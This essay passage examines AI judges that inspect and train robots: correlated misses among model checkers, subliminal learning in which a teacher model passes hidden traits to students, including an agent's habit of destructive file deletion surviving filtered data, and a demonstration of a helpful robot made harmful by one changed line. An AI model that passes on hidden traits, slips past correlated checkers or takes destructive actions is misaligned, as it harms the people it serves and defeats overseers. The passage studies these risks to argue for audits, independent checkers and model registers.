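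The most thorough test so far suggests that such judges detect some kinds of fault better than others. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best three picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, whereas a random choice would have been right less than half the time. They were much weaker when a robot did the wrong thing competently. An object put neatly in the wrong place looks more like progress than a dropped one does, and even the specialised judges detected at most half of these mistakes. A pill swallowed after the fifth offer would probably look like progress too. None of the judges could report that the camera hadn't shown enough to decide.

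Training a robot to score well with a judge can make these gaps worse. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this training raised the robot's success rate but also the number of times the robot failed by handling the wrong object. *Physical AI* (2026) warns more generally that a judge that is accurate on old recordings may not be reliable once training leads the robot to behave in new ways. A stricter pass mark helps somewhat. The judge in *VLAW* (2026) passed too many failures when it answered only yes or no. It passed far fewer once the researchers accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 80%. However, a stricter pass mark may also reject more good attempts.

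Other models screen what a robot is about to do, as AutoRT did when it used a constitution to screen proposed tasks. Some score several possible movements and choose the best, and others raise an alarm during a task. Liang and colleagues explain that an alarm based on the control model's internal signals can go off before anything visibly goes wrong, but engineers have to refit it for each model. An alarm based on external observations can work with many robots.

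A model can judge well when the question is clear. *SayDo* (2026) tests whether language models controlling a simulated robot carry out hazardous instructions, and its model judge agreed with a person in 48 of 50 cases. Both disagreements came from the same task, which involved a candle. Two errors are weak evidence of a pattern, but if a second judge tends to make the same mistakes as the first, adding it won't help much.

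### When two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share that gets past both is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share that each one misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, 55 get through instead of 10.

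| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |

This correlation is high for language models, though nobody seems to have measured it for models that inspect robots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If the average correlation is *ρ*, *k* judges are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes, which gives about 2.2 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such shared error would be expected if the judges were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared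 with 71.8% for the best single model.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the two came from different companies. In the table, if each checker's misses fall from 10% to 5% while the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share that gets past both falls only from 5.5% to 4.1%. The paper also found that models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, so a maker that uses its best robot's model to grade its cheaper robots will probably get inflated scores.

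A checker of a different kind can therefore be more useful than one of the same kind, even if it misses more faults. A simple program that counts how often the robot holds out the glass might miss 30% of faults. If its misses were independent of the first checker's, only 3% of faults would get past both. More would get past if the second checker were instead a model that missed only 10% of faults but whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's. This supports the Etzionis' comparison with a circuit breaker.

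### What a teacher passes on

Errors can also build up from one generation of robots to the next. Suppose 98% of a trait, such as stopping after a second refusal, survives each time one robot teaches another. After ten rounds, about 82% (0.98¹⁰) is left, and after 34 rounds, about half. Each pupil would seem almost identical to its teacher, so comparing only neighbouring generations would reveal little of the change. The same arithmetic applies to bad traits, so a habit of nagging would also be about 82% intact after ten rounds.

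The calculation assumes that nobody corrects anything. If people tested every generation against the original requirement and restored half of what was missing, the trait would settle at about 98%. But they can only restore what they think to test, and a teacher may pass on traits that nobody can see in its lessons.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported such an effect in language models in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published the work in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names a cat more often than it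 did before this training.

Other researchers have since replicated the result. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), the share of student answers naming a cat as a loved animal rose from 8% to 42%. When the teacher had been told to hate cats, it still rose to 39%, so the students had picked up the topic more than the attitude.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same starting model. One explanation, in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), is that a preference slightly changes which numbers a model produces, in a way peculiar to that model, so only a student with the same peculiarities can pick up the preference from the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer in either direction between two model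 families.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to the condition. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in the comparison group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students met that standard, typically by less than one point. Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a common way to train small models from large ones.

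Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile because it mostly disappeared when they changed the standard instruction at the start of a conversation, and entirely when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the parameters, though in a much smaller model.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested something closer to a robot's work than a harmless preference for cats. They trained a software agent, the teacher, to delete files and accounts, had it carry out safe tasks, and removed every record that mentioned deletion. A student model trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Some of the increase came from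 the training format rather than the teacher's habit, and the result ranged from 9% to 60% between training runs. Even so, removing every visible example of deletion didn't make the records safe to train on.

A judge may pass on traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) ran 48 experiments in which students wrote invented syllables or numbers and a judge with a favourite animal scored what they wrote. The students saw only the scores, yet in 17 experiments their preferences shifted towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none when the judge came from a different family of models. Judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers could also influence what students said, which would be a problem if a care robot learned to favour persuasion from the robot that checks it.

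These experiments all used language models, including some that also handle images, and none trained a robot to move. Robot control models often start from such models, so the effect is plausible in robots, but nobody has shown it there. The effect requires a shared starting model, and makers could meet that condition without noticing. For instance, the judge in *VLAW* is a version of Qwen3-VL, the model family that Amjith and colleagues used.

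### A helpful robot with one line changed

A robot teacher could also go wrong because somebody alters it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how hard that would be, using two small humanoid robots and a version of the shell game. One robot stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons and didn't know which was correct. The other robot acted as the person's assistant and knew the answer.

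About once a second, the assistant worked out from the person's direction which button she was heading for. It then considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either one. For each action it predicted where both of them would end up, and gave each a score that rose with distance from the wrong button. One line of the program determined how to use these scores:

- To help, the robot chose the action with the best score for the person.
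- To compete, it chose the action with the best score for itself.
- To harm, it put a minus sign in front of the person's score and chose the highest result.

The helpful version waved its arms and pointed to the correct button whenever the person went the wrong way. The competitive version went to the correct button itself. The aggressive version pointed to the wrong button when she was about to choose correctly, and did nothing when she was already making a mistake.

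In this simple demonstration, the "person" was a robot programmed to follow any advice, while a real person might stop listening after losing twice. A trained control model also has no single line of code that specifies whom to help, but its reward serves much the same purpose. A care robot that can predict what will reassure a patient can also predict what will wear her down, so making a robot more considerate doesn't make it harder to misuse.

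The danger is greater for a robot that teaches others, because a change to it could spread to all its pupils. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They doubted this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation. A law could require two people from different organisations to approve any change to a teaching robot's reward, which would at least make secret changes harder.

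### What people would still have to do

People would have to choose the values, because a judge can only apply a criterion it was given or picked up in training. They should also keep that criterion in writing, outside the chain of teachers. If the tenth robot's examiner learned what counts as a refusal from the ninth robot, the two could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

They would also have to audit samples of the machines' work, including recordings that the judge has passed. If they look only at those it flags, they will never see what it misses. If a random sample of 300 passed recordings contained no faults, they could be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that fewer than 1% of all passed recordings are faulty. Human auditors also miss rare faults, but Kohli's results suggest that their mistakes are more independent of one another than the models' are. People were worth 5.8 votes on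 the measure by which nine models were worth 2.2.

A maker could limit how far one fault spreads by training its robots with one family of models and inspecting them with another that had a different starting model, different data and different teachers. This is expensive, and choosing an inspector from a different company is not enough, because Kohli's seven model families shared errors. A regulator could measure the checkers' independence by planting 1,000 known faults. If each checker missed 100 and both missed the same 55, the correlation between their misses would be 0.5, and the regulator could ask for a different second checker.

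When a teacher turns out to be faulty, somebody has to find and withdraw its pupils. If the teacher and each of its descendants taught three models, there would be 120 descendants after four rounds, possibly in the products of several companies. A public register could record which teachers, generated data and judges were used to make each released model. Retraining the pupils on a cleaned version of the same lessons might not be enough, given what Dang and colleagues found. The maker would need a version from before the fault to go back to, and staff who still know how to train a robot without another robot's help.
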